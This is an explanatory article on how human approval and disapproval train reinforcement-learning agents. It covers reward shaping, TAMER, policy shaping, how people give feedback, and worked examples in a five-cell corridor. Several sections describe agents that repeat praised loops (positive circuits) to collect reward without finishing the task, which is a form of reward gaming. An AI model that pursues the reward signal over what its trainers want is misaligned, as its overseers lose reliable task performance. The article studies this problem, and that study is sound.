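# Human feedback and exploration in reinforcement learning: how approval steers an agent, and why it can loop on what was praised

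## An agent that learns by trial, and a person who approves or disapproves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, and an action can affect much later rewards as well as the next one. In the second edition of their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto single out trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the features that most distinguish the method.

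Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, such as a point for winning the game or a penalty for every second in the maze. A person can also give the reward live, by watching the agent and pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) calls these signals human reward. The agent receives each signal as a positive or negative number with a time stamp and uses it to choose later actions. Trainers have used this method to teach agents to play Tetris and to work through a simulated cooking task.

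### A corridor of five cells

A toy task illustrates the vocabulary. Five cells are arranged in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 1, and the goal is cell 5. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right, except that a move left from cell 1 hits the wall and leaves it in place. A trainer watches and gives +1 for each step towards the goal and -0.5 for each step back, including a bump against the wall. The trainer wants the agent to reach cell 5 as quickly as possible.

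The *state* is the information the agent has about its situation, which here is the number of the cell. The *actions* are left and right. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. "Always go right" and "toss a coin in every cell" are both policies.

The agent receives the trainer's rewards as numbers but has no access to the rule behind them. Many systems therefore fit a function, the *human reward model*, to those numbers. It predicts the human reward for an action in a state, including actions the trainer has not yet judged. In the corridor, the model would be a table of eight entries, two actions for each of the four cells from which the agent can move. For a robot with a camera, it has to generalise from the situations the trainer saw to many that nobody has judged.

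Reward is immediate. What most agents maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones scaled down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 every term but the first vanishes, so the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Researchers call such an agent *myopic*. At γ = 1 a reward in the far future counts as much as the next one. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99. How much a reward is discounted per second also depends on the length of a step. Knox and Stone point to a 2011 system by Pilarski and colleagues that used γ = 0.99 with 5-millisecond steps, so a reward one second ahead kept only about 13% of its value.

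The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate action values can simply choose the available action with the largest Q. Accurate values are hard to get because the agent has to estimate them from long sequences of experience. A myopic agent avoids this difficulty because at γ = 0 the action value equals the immediate reward. It only has to learn to predict the trainer's response to its next action.

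It also matters whether the task ends. An *episodic* task ends when the agent reaches a goal or a failure, which is mathematically equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. The corridor is episodic because reaching cell 5 ends the episode. The agent then goes back to cell 1, and any later reward belongs to a new episode. A *continuing* task never ends for the agent. The corridor becomes continuing if the step into cell 5 leads straight back to cell 1 and reward keeps adding to the same total, which is how Knox and Stone converted their own test tasks. The corridor and the available moves are the same in both versions, but the agent maximises a different sum, and the difference turns out to be large when the trainer is generous.

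### Trying what has not yet paid

When a person approves of a step to the right, the agent learns that the step was good, but not whether a step to the left would have been better. Sutton and Barto call this evaluative feedback, as opposed to instructive feedback, which names the correct action, and they trace the need for exploration to it. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the one the agent currently judges best, to learn about them, and *exploitation* means taking the one it judges best, so a single action can't do both.

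In their demonstration of what happens without exploration, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, with no trainer involved. Each action gives a noisy reward around a fixed average that the agent does not know. They ran 2,000 randomly generated problems for 1,000 steps each. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate received a reward of about 1 per step, compared with a best possible of about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action were disappointing, and it never tried that action again.

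The simplest remedy is *ε-greedy* choice. With a small probability ε, the agent picks at random among all actions, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose the corridor agent estimates the value of going right as 1 and of going left as -0.5, and ε is 0.1. Then it goes left with probability 0.1 × ½ = 0.05, and right with probability 0.95.

*Softmax* choice turns each action's score into a probability with the formula P(a) = exp(H(a)) / Σ exp(H(b)), where H is the score and the sum runs over all the actions. With the same two numbers as scores, right gets 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.61) = 0.82 and left gets 0.18. In Sutton and Barto's version, the scores are learned preferences, which can't be read as amounts of reward. Other designs use estimated action values as scores, often divided by a "temperature" that sets how strongly the choice favours the action with the highest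 value.

These rules behave differently as training goes on. The ε-greedy agent keeps stepping left 5% of the time, however bad its estimate of left becomes. Under softmax, the share of left steps shrinks as the gap between the scores widens. With scores of 5 and -0.5, it is already about 0.4%. Strong and repeated approval can therefore bring exploration close to a halt under softmax without anyone deciding to stop it.

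Exploration also limits how often an agent can choose the best action. In the ten-action problems, an agent with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action early but could never choose it more than 91% of the time, because it kept making random moves. An agent with ε = 0.01 improved more slowly but would eventually have overtaken it. A common compromise is to lower ε over time. In one experiment, Knox and Stone started ε at 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.998 after every episode, which nearly eliminated random moves over 4,000 episodes.

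### Why put a person there at all

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. Sutton and Barto give the example of a household robot, which has to do a complicated set of things well. Even small tasks can go wrong. In one of their exercises, a maze robot gets +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, and it shows no improvement however long it trains. With no discounting, a slow escape gets the same reward as a quick one. They write that in practice designers often find a reward by informal trial and error, adjusting the numbers and starting again when they dislike what the agent does. Human judgment is therefore already part of the process, and live feedback lets the agent learn from it directly. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that reinforcement learning always has people in the loop, even when the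 finished agent works alone. They see the clearest advantage of human involvement where a reward function is hard or impossible to define. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still treats enabling people to specify their objectives as a central challenge in AI.

Chatbots are the best-known case, because no formula scores how helpful an answer is. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It replaces a hand-written reward function with a person who compares stretches of behaviour and indicates which is preferable, as *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Developers fit a reward model to those comparisons and train the policy to score well on it. In the "online" form, they then collect new judgments on what the updated policy produces, update the reward model and repeat the process. The person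 ranks alternatives instead of approving or disapproving of each action as it happens, but the agent still learns to maximise a learned prediction of what people like. Trainers tend to find ranking easier than judging each action, according to *CueLearner* (2025).

The other reason for a trainer is speed. Suppose the corridor had no trainer, only a reward at cell 5, and the agent began by choosing each move by coin toss. It would take 20 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, though the shortest route is 4. In a corridor of 50 cells, the average is 2,450 steps and the shortest route is 49. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every reward is zero, so it can't learn which way to go. A trainer who responds to every step removes this wait, because the agent receives its first +1 on its first correct move.

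With physical robots, people often go beyond approval and correct the machine or take over its controls. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, credits these interventions with turning random exploration into structured data collection and making learning much faster. But a person has to stay vigilant throughout, and fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely anyone can train this way. Liu therefore tries to get the benefit of correction without the person. *CueLearner* notes that learning a robust reward model from people can also take a large number of human judgments. Because feedback is scarce, it matters which behaviour the agent shows the trainer.

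### Collecting reward and doing the task

Knox and Stone distinguish the *task objective* from the *learning objective*. The task objective is what the trainer wants and judges the agent by. The learning objective is what the agent maximises, for instance the undiscounted sum of future human reward. An agent can do very well on its learning objective and badly on the task. In the corridor, task performance depends on how many steps the agent takes to reach cell 5, while the reward it collects is a running total of +1s and -0.5s. The trainer hopes that a high total goes with a short trip, but the definitions don't guarantee this.

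Sutton and Barto advise rewarding an agent for what one wants achieved, not for how it gets there. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning. If it is also rewarded for taking pieces, it may find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. The corridor's trainer breaks this rule at every step by rewarding progress, but those rewards also help the agent learn much faster than it would from a single reward at the goal. Much of the trouble with using approval as a reward comes from this conflict, and it takes two forms.

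In a *positive circuit*, the agent repeats a sequence of actions that returns it to its starting state with a net gain in reward. It has also estimated the value of going to the goal, but its estimate for the loop is higher.

*Narrowing of exploration* happens when the agent keeps to behaviour that has already earned reward and so never learns the value of other behaviour. Its estimates for the path to the goal are missing or wrong because it has rarely taken that path.

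An agent may pace up and down near the start because it lacks information about the rewards or because the rewards favour pacing, and the two cases can look the same to the trainer. A simple check would be to give the agent the complete reward table, all eight entries, and have it recompute its policy. If the pacing stops, the agent lacked information that more exploration could have supplied. If the pacing continues, the rewards favour the loop under that learning objective, and the trainer or the designer has to change the rewards or the objective.

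## How approval and disapproval change the next action

Suppose the corridor agent steps right from cell 2 and the trainer presses the approval key. The agent's next action in cell 2 depends on how the designer uses the resulting +1. The designer can include it in the reward, use it to update a model of the trainer, use it only when choosing actions, or add it to a running count of votes for and against each action. Depending on the method, the same key press may alter a single entry in a table or change the agent's behaviour in every cell.

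### Adding the signal to the reward

The traditional route treats approval as extra reward. If the task already has a programmed reward R, the agent learns from the sum

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βH(s, a)

where H is the human reward and β is a weight that the designer chooses. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. A simulated kitchen robot that Thomaz and Breazeal built in 2006 learned from such a sum. The total then passes through whatever learning rule the agent already uses. A standard one, SARSA, corrects the value of an action after each step:

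Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R′ + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the agent lands in, a′ is the action it takes there, and the step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose all values start at zero, the corridor itself gives no reward for this step, β = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The trainer's +1 raises Q(2, right) from 0 to 0.1. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 now goes right from cell 2 95% of the time, because it favors the action with the higher value, however small the difference. For a softmax agent, the chance of going right rises only from 50% to about 52%. A -1 would have the opposite effect, and the ε-greedy agent would go left 95% of the time.

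The signal then spreads to earlier steps. When the agent next walks from cell 1 to cell 2 and goes right again, the rule adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 to Q(1, right), even if the trainer doesn't comment on that step. With repetition, approval in one cell raises the value of every route into it. This helps when the praised cell is on the way to the goal, but it also gives the agent a reason to return to the cell for more approval, which is how positive circuits start.

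Another difficulty is that nobody knows how many points a key press is worth. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points per signal in two small video games. They settled on 100 for Pac-Man and 1 for Frogger, where a frog must cross a road without being run over. In Frogger, values above 1 could send the agent into an endless loop when feedback was rare or inconsistent. In Pac-Man, the agent shuttled between two neighbouring cells until the ghost came near.

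### Fitting a model of the trainer

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, drops both the programmed reward and the sum over future rewards. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) argue that an agent can do without them because the trainer's signal already takes long-term consequences into account. A person who disapproves of a move in draughts, for example, usually does so because of where the move will lead. The agent can therefore be myopic, and learning to predict the trainer's signals is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples.

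At each time step the agent checks whether a signal has arrived. If so, it compares the signal with the prediction of its human reward model, written Ĥ, and adjusts the model to shrink the error. If no signal has arrived, the model stays as it was, so silence teaches the agent nothing. The agent then looks at its current state and takes the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

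If the model is a table and the step size is 0.2, one +1 moves Ĥ(2, right) from 0 to 0.2. The agent then goes right whenever it is in cell 2, until another signal changes the ranking. If the signal is -1 instead, the entry moves to -0.2 and the agent goes left. The basic algorithm has no ε, so it never picks an action at random when one action has the highest prediction. Only the order of the predictions within a state matters, so even if every number in the table were wrong, the agent would still behave as the trainer wants if the correct action had the highest prediction in each cell.

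In a table, a signal about cell 2 doesn't change the prediction for cell 3. A model that generalises predicts from features of the situation, and the choice of features determines how far each signal spreads. If the corridor model's only input were the direction of movement, a single +1 for stepping right would raise the prediction for "right" in all four cells. That would suit this trainer, but a trainer who wanted the agent to go right at first and turn back at cell 4 could never teach it with that model, because the signals given in cell 4 and those given in the earlier cells would counteract each other.

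Knox and colleagues also tried a model that predicted human reward from the state alone, and the agent learned nothing appreciable. They point out that the trainer would have to rank all the states correctly for such a model to work. When the model also includes actions, the trainer's feedback only has to distinguish the best action in each state from the others.

In Tetris, the agent places a piece every two seconds or more, so it's clear which placement a signal refers to. But a moving car or robot may act many times per second, and it does several other things before the trainer can see a mistake and press the key. Knox and colleagues therefore divide each signal among recent steps, in proportion to how likely the trainer is to have been responding to each. Steps in the last 0.3 seconds get no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. Credit for earlier steps follows a gamma distribution,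 which rises quickly and tails off slowly. They took its shape from a 1984 psychology experiment on how long people need to search a display and press a button.

With the parameters Knox and colleagues suggest and steps a fifth of a second long, the step that ended 0.3 seconds before a +1 would get about 0.16 of it. The three steps before that would get 0.26, 0.21 and 0.15, and still older steps would share the remaining 0.22 or so. A single key press therefore gives credit to a short stretch of behaviour, including some actions the trainer had no opinion about. The agent needs further signals at other moments to separate those actions from the ones the trainer meant to praise. Knox and colleagues offered this curve as a conjecture and had not tested it against alternatives.

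In Tetris, agents trained this way cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. At that stage, one program that learned from the game's own reward cleared 5 lines, and it took 120 games to reach its peak of 50. Three other methods had not cleared any lines by the third game, but the best of them cleared more than 586,000 per game after 3,000 games. The trainer gets the agent to decent play very quickly, but after that the agent is limited by what the trainer can see and chooses to comment on.

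### Changing the choice and leaving the values alone

An agent trained only on human feedback learns quickly at first, but its final performance is limited. This suggests using a model of the trainer's feedback to guide an agent that also learns from a programmed reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways to do this. Their task was mountain car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of a hill, losing one point for every time step. Nineteen people had already trained TAMER agents on this task, and Knox and Stone used the human reward models from two of them, a typical trainer and the best one.

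Two of the eight methods affect only the choice of action. *Action biasing* adds the predicted human reward to the action value at the moment of choosing:

a = argmaxₐ [Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)]

In *control sharing*, the agent has probability β, capped at 1, of taking the action with the highest predicted human reward. Otherwise, it chooses as it normally would. Under either method, the agent updates Q from the programmed reward alone.

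Suppose early experience has misled the corridor agent, so that in cell 2 it values right at 1.0 and left at 1.3. The model of the trainer predicts +1 for right and -0.5 for left. With β = 0.1, the totals are 1.1 for right and 1.25 for left, so the agent still goes left. With β = 0.5, they are 1.5 and 1.05, so it goes right. It then receives the actual reward for that step and uses it to correct its estimate. Under control sharing with β = 0.5, the agent follows the model half the time, regardless of the size of the prediction. A predicted +0.01 for right would have the same effect as +1, provided it was the highest prediction.

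Knox and Stone found that action biasing earned the most reward over 500 episodes with both trainers' models, followed by control sharing. Only these two methods earned more over the whole run than an agent that simply obeyed the best trainer's model. Adding the predictions to the reward also beat the unaided learner, but by a smaller margin. Another of the eight methods used the model to score each state and rewarded the agent for moving to a state with a higher score, but this had almost no effect. Knox and Stone infer that approval mostly ranks the actions available in a state and carries little information about which states are better, although the trainers may have adapted to a system that ignored such information.

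The starting values also made a large difference. In mountain car, the agent loses a point at every step, so starting all values at 0 is too optimistic, and they can only fall. If the trainer's model steers the agent towards one action, that action's value falls first, and the untried actions, still at 0, look better. The agent then has to try them to learn that they are worse. Knox and Stone got better results when they started the values near -120, about what a good driver scores. Approved actions could then rise in value as the agent tried them.

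In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the comparison with four of the methods and added a second task, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Here adding human reward to the programmed reward made no significant difference, even at the best weight they tried. Action biasing and control sharing beat both the unaided learner and the trainer's own model, over the whole run and at its end. A method that used the prediction both to choose actions and to update their values performed somewhere in between. Methods did better the more they influenced the choice of action and the less they interfered with the action values.

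They also let a trainer step in while the agent was learning from the programmed reward. The weight β rose in the parts of the task where the trainer had recently given feedback and stayed low elsewhere, which kept one correction from disturbing everything the agent had already learned. Even the least successful version earned almost twice the unaided agent's reward on the cart task. But each condition had only three runs, and the trainer was one of the two authors, who knew how the system would respond.

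### Counting approval as evidence

All the methods so far turn approval into an amount of something. Griffith and colleagues propose to treat it as a label, "right" or "wrong", on the action just taken. They call the approach *policy shaping* and their algorithm Advise. For each action in each state, the agent keeps the number Δ, which is the count of "right" labels minus the count of "wrong" ones. It also has an estimate C of how often the trainer's labels are correct. If nothing else is known about the action, the probability that it is right is

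C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With no labels, or equal numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels, Δ is 0 and the probability is 0.5. If C = 0.8, one "right" label raises the probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80, two raise it to 0.94, and three to about 0.985. One "wrong" label alone gives 0.20. Each "right" label multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" label divides them by 4. The same labels move the agent less when the trainer is less reliable. At C = 0.55, three "right" labels raise the probability only to 0.65, and at C = 0.5 labels have no effect.

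Griffith and colleagues then assume that each state has exactly one correct action, so approval of one action also counts against the others. They combine this feedback with what the agent has learned for itself by multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose that in cell 2 the agent estimates from its own experience that right has a 30% chance of being best. After one approval of right, the products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for right and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for left, so the agent goes right with probability 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. If its own estimate had been only 1%, the same approval would raise it to about 4%. The trainer's influence shrinks as the agent gathers more evidence of its own, so a designer does not have to reduce it.

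Approval in cell 2 doesn't change the reward, so it can't make arriving there more attractive. It doesn't help in cell 3 either, because each count applies to one state and one action. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network that generalises the labels to similar situations. In simulated experiments, their version matched or beat the alternatives on average. Like the models in TAMER, the network covers more situations but sometimes applies a label where the trainer did not mean it.

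In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues defend treating feedback as a label on the agent's last move. They argue that if the agent instead adds up the signals, a trainer who sees a bad mistake must make the penalty larger than all the approval the agent will later earn for limiting the damage. Few people keep track of such totals, and judging whether the last move was good is much easier.

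They object that the formula counts each repeated label as an independent judgment, although a person who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. At C = 0.8, three mistaken approvals would leave the agent 98.5% sure that the move is good, even though all three repeat the same error.

### How the routes compare

Griffith and colleagues compared four of these methods on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated trainer whose reliability they could control. In the table, a score of 0 means no improvement over the same learner without feedback, and 1 means the best possible total over 300 episodes. Each cell gives the Pac-Man score first, then the Frogger score.

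| Simulated trainer | Added to reward | Action biasing | Control sharing | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on every action, always correct | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.77 / 0.45 |
| Comments on half, 80% correct | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.09 | -0.18 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Comments on a tenth, always correct | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| Comments on every action, 55% correct | -0.47 / 0.00 | -0.33 / 0.05 | -2.87 / -0.32 | -0.01 / 0.02 |

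Advise clearly outperforms the other methods when the feedback is perfect, and it is the only one that never does noticeably worse than no feedback. Action biasing does better than Advise in Pac-Man with the moderately reliable trainer.

Control sharing was one of the two best methods on mountain car and the cart task, but here it is the worst. The settings explain much of this. In Griffith and colleagues' version, a single label was enough for the feedback to determine the agent's action in that state, and this effect took about a thousand time steps to wear off. With labels little better than chance, the agent spent much of its time following noise. Knox and Stone's models came from complete training sessions with one person, so they were far more consistent.

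The comparison also favours Advise in some respects. The experimenters gave every state a single right action by putting a 10-point penalty on any other action that was equally good. Advise used the true value of C, while the other methods kept the weights that had worked best with perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues would count this in its favour, since C describes the trainer, while the other weights must also suit the task. When they enlarged Frogger to more than 33,000 states and kept all the settings, Advise still helped, but the other three methods had almost no effect.

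Cederborg and colleagues recruited 26 volunteers to judge recorded games of Pac-Man, and the agent scored higher with their feedback than with a simulated trainer's. It played 1,000 games using the volunteers' judgments, with C set to 0.7. On one board it averaged 426 points without feedback, 444 with the simulated trainer and 462 with the volunteers. On another board the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated trainer was based on one way to win and marked every departure from it as wrong, including moves that would have won by another path. The volunteers approved of several good strategies. They were judging recordings, though, and a trainer who watches a live agent sees different behaviour as the agent changes.

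### What praise settles and disapproval leaves open

In the corridor, praise for right has the same effect as disapproval of left, because there are only two actions. With more actions, an approval gives the agent more information than a disapproval. Pac-Man can move in four directions, so before any feedback each has a 25% chance of being the right one. Under the Advise rule with C = 0.8, one approval raises the praised direction to 57% and leaves 14% for each of the others. One disapproval lowers the criticised direction to 8% and raises the others to only 31% each. If the trainer never makes mistakes, one approval identifies the right direction, while one disapproval still leaves three to choose from.

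Approval and disapproval affect what the agent tries next in different ways. For example, suppose an agent faces the same four-way choice repeatedly, always takes the action with the highest predicted human reward, and picks at random among ties. If the trainer only disapproves, the agent rules out each wrong action after one attempt and needs 2.5 attempts on average to find the right one. If the trainer only praises, the agent learns nothing from wrong attempts and may repeat them, so it needs 4 attempts on average. Approval also ends the search, so if the trainer praises an action that is merely acceptable, the agent keeps repeating it and never tries the better one. If the trainer had disapproved of that action, the agent would have tried another.

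Disapproval also comes too late to change the choice it concerns. Suppose the corridor agent steps left from cell 3 and receives a -1. The feedback applies to cell 3, but the agent is now in cell 2. As Griffith and colleagues describe, Thomaz and Breazeal dealt with this by adding an "undo" to negative feedback. After updating its values, the agent returned to the previous state, where it could choose again.

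### Guidance before the act

Trainers often use rewards to try to influence an action before the agent takes it. In a study by Thomaz and Breazeal, people used a mouse to give positive and negative rewards to a robot learning to bake a cake in a simulated kitchen. They could attach a reward to a particular object. Knox and colleagues recount that when the robot faced an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, 15 of 18 people rewarded that object, although the robot had never touched it. From these cases and from interviews, Thomaz and Breazeal concluded that many of the rewards were for what the robot was about to do. A learner that applies such a reward to its last action will credit the wrong action.

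They therefore gave people a separate way to say it. In the new version, a trainer could click on an object to direct the robot's attention, and the robot chose its next action at random from the ones that involved that object. Rewards worked as before. If the robot has six possible actions and two involve the bowl, one click on the bowl rules out the other four, which the trainer would otherwise have to wait for and criticise.

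Thomaz and Breazeal compared people who had this option with people who could only give rewards. The guided robots learned the task in about half as many attempts, visited about half as many different states, and had roughly 40% fewer failed attempts. For a robot that can break things, the drop in failures may matter more than the speed. But visiting fewer states also gives the guided robot less experience of situations outside the route its trainer had in mind. Cederborg and colleagues cite later work by the same pair in which guidance made the robot's skills more focused and less diverse, which is a mild narrowing of exploration.

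A trainer can also give all the guidance before the agent starts moving. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) want to find long sequences of edits to software design models, but they test their method on a simpler problem. The agent is a vehicle that has to cross a frozen lake of 12 by 12 tiles, a fifth of which are holes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner and nothing otherwise. An adviser rates some tiles from -2 to +2 and gives each rating an uncertainty between 0 and 1. This advice changes the agent's initial probability of moving onto a rated tile from each neighbouring tile. The agent then explores and learns from the programmed reward as usual.

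The formula comes from subjective logic, a system for calculating with uncertain opinions. The strongest positive mark, +2, divides a move's odds by u, and the strongest negative mark, -2, multiplies them by u. With four directions, each starts at 25%. A +2 with u = 0.5 turns odds of 1 to 3 into 2 to 3, which is 40%, or about 35% after rescaling so that the four directions sum to 1. At u = 0.8, the same mark raises the move to only about 28%. A -2 with u = 0.5 lowers it to about 16%, and a -2 with u = 0 lowers it to zero.

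Without advice, the agent reached the goal in about 698 of 10,000 episodes. With one person advising on a tenth of the tiles and u = 0, it reached the goal in 9,768. That number fell to 6,121 at u = 0.4 and 1,126 at u = 0.8. With advice on only a twentieth of the tiles (about seven) and u = 0, the agent still succeeded in 8,051 episodes. From u = 0.6 upwards, the differences from the unadvised agent were not statistically significant over the 30 runs of each condition.

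Dagenais and David conclude that advice helps even when it is uncertain, but their experiment can't show how the method copes with bad advice. The adviser was one of the two authors and could see the whole map, and the experimenters set the uncertainty by hand. The fall from 9,768 to 1,126 therefore measures what an agent loses by distrusting someone who knows the answer. Griffith and colleagues found the same loss when they gave Advise an estimate of C = 0.55 for a trainer who was right 80% of the time, which left the agent little better off than without feedback. Too much trust can also hurt the agent. A mistaken -2 at u = 0 gives a move a starting probability of zero, and an agent that never makes the move can't discover that the adviser was wrong.

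## What human trainers reward, and what they mean by it

Trainers approve more than they disapprove from the start, even though most of a beginner's moves are mistakes. In Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, 18 people trained a simulated kitchen robot with signals between -1 and +1, and earned $5 to $10 depending on how much of the task the robot could later do alone. On average, 69.8% of a person's signals were positive.

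Most people already gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training (16 of the 18, Knox and Stone report), well before the robot behaved correctly. This is evidence against Thomaz and colleagues' first suspicion, that people praised the robot simply because it had improved.

Knox and Stone call this tendency reward positivity. They looked for it in their own earlier data by adding up the signals from 27 people who had taught Tetris and 19 who had taught mountain car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave exactly equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more approval than disapproval even though their agents could not clear ten lines per game, and many of those agents averaged less than one.

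Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may stop criticizing it because criticism seems to have no effect. This kind of robot doesn't visibly react to a single -1, so the trainer may think it is ignoring the criticism.

Reward positivity also depends on the learner. In a later experiment by Knox and Stone, 42 people taught a simulated robot to find its way through a grid of 30 cells, and the robot's discount factor, γ, varied from person to person. At γ = 0, all ten trainers gave more positive than negative reward. At γ = 0.7, five of eight did, and one gave equal amounts. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more negative than positive reward. One person who taught an agent with γ = 0.9 complained that the reward key got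 little response and that "only [the punishment] key stroke worked". Across all five settings, two thirds of the trainers gave more positive than negative reward. A designer can therefore expect a surplus of approval from most people, but can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

### When people reward, and when they stop

Trainers also reward things the agent hasn't done yet, as most people did when they clicked on the kitchen robot's empty bowl. Thomaz and colleagues had told participants that their messages were feedback, but for 8 of the 18 people, fewer than half of the rewards attached to an object were for the object the robot had last used. Many of them tried to point the robot towards the next object, but stopped when they noticed that this "did not seem to be working". It didn't work because the program treated a reward attached to an object like any other reward.

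The kitchen trainers also gave more feedback as the session went on. They gave about 0.77 signals per action over the whole session, and by the third quarter many were giving one or more per action. In interviews, they said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to comment less as they got used to teaching, based on earlier work by Isbell and colleagues with Cobot, a software agent that learned from people in a text-based online community.

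In the dog-training experiments described below, people praised correct steps less strongly as the dog became reliable. The kitchen robot's trainers increased their feedback, but the robot was still visibly improving at the time. Both results may be right if people comment more often while they see progress and praise less warmly once the behaviour is routine.

When a trainer stops rewarding a step, an agent that maximises reward lowers its estimate for that step and may drop behaviour that the trainer considers learned. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, point out that people don't expect each other to learn this way. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. After the student graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but the student still writes clearly. If he had written that way only for praise, he would have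 had no reason to continue.

### Approval as an amount and approval as a message

An agent can treat a trainer's approval as *reinforcement* or as *communication*. If it treats approval as reinforcement, it chooses the actions with the highest expected return, so the trainer must design rewards that give the desired behaviour the highest return. If it treats approval as communication, it uses the signals as evidence of what the trainer wants, infers which policy would make them likely, and follows that policy.

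Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), express the second reading as a learner that uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. They call it *action-signalling*. The learner starts with a list of policies that the teacher might have in mind, each with a probability. After a history h of states, actions and signals, it updates them:

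P(π | h) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

Here π is one candidate policy, P(π) is its probability before any feedback, and f₁ is the signal that followed action a₁ in state s₁. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. The other factors measure how well each signal fits the candidate, and depend only on whether the action was the one that π prescribes:

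P(f | action is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kf))

P(f | action is wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(kf))

The constant k sets how much weight the learner gives a signal, and Ho and colleagues used k = 2. In each state, the learner takes the action with the highest total probability across all the candidates.

The corridor has 16 candidate policies, because each of four cells can have "left" or "right" as its correct action. Suppose all 16 start out equally likely. The agent steps right from cell 2 and receives +1. This signal has a likelihood of 0.88 under policies with "right" in cell 2 and 0.12 under the others, so the agent is now 88% sure that right is correct there. A second +1 for the same step would bring it to 98%. A signal of zero is equally likely under both groups, so this agent keeps what it has learned when the praise stops.

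Suppose that after its first +1 the agent steps left from cell 3 and receives -0.5. It is back in cell 2 with a total reward of 0.5, and a maximiser can gain another 0.5 each time it repeats the loop. The action-signalling learner treats the same feedback as evidence against repeating the loop, because it now assigns an 88% probability to right being the correct action in cell 2 and a 73% probability to right being correct in cell 3.

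This learner is equivalent to the Advise rule with C at about 0.88 if each state has a single correct action, the starting probabilities are equal, and the only signals are +1 and -1. The Bayesian form is more general because the designer can choose which policies the learner considers and their starting probabilities.

It is often impossible to tell whether a teacher means a reward as an incentive or as a label that marks an action as right. If a rat has to press one lever once, a pellet works equally well as either. The two meanings can lead to different feedback when the learner can return to an earlier state. A teacher who thinks in incentives should avoid positive circuits, which are loops that earn a net reward each time around, because a reward-maximising learner will exploit them, but a teacher who is labelling actions as right or wrong has no reason to. The positive circuits that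 people leave in their feedback are therefore a clue to how they think about the learner.

### Virtual dogs on a garden path

In 2015, Ho, Littman and colleagues reported two experiments built on this idea in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles and has to reach a house at the top right without entering the garden, which covers the four tiles at the bottom right. The correct route is two steps up the left side, then two steps right along the top.

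In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 separate moves, one for every possible step on the board. A differently coloured dog made each move, so nobody was following one animal's progress. After each move, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (-1) through scolding (-0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

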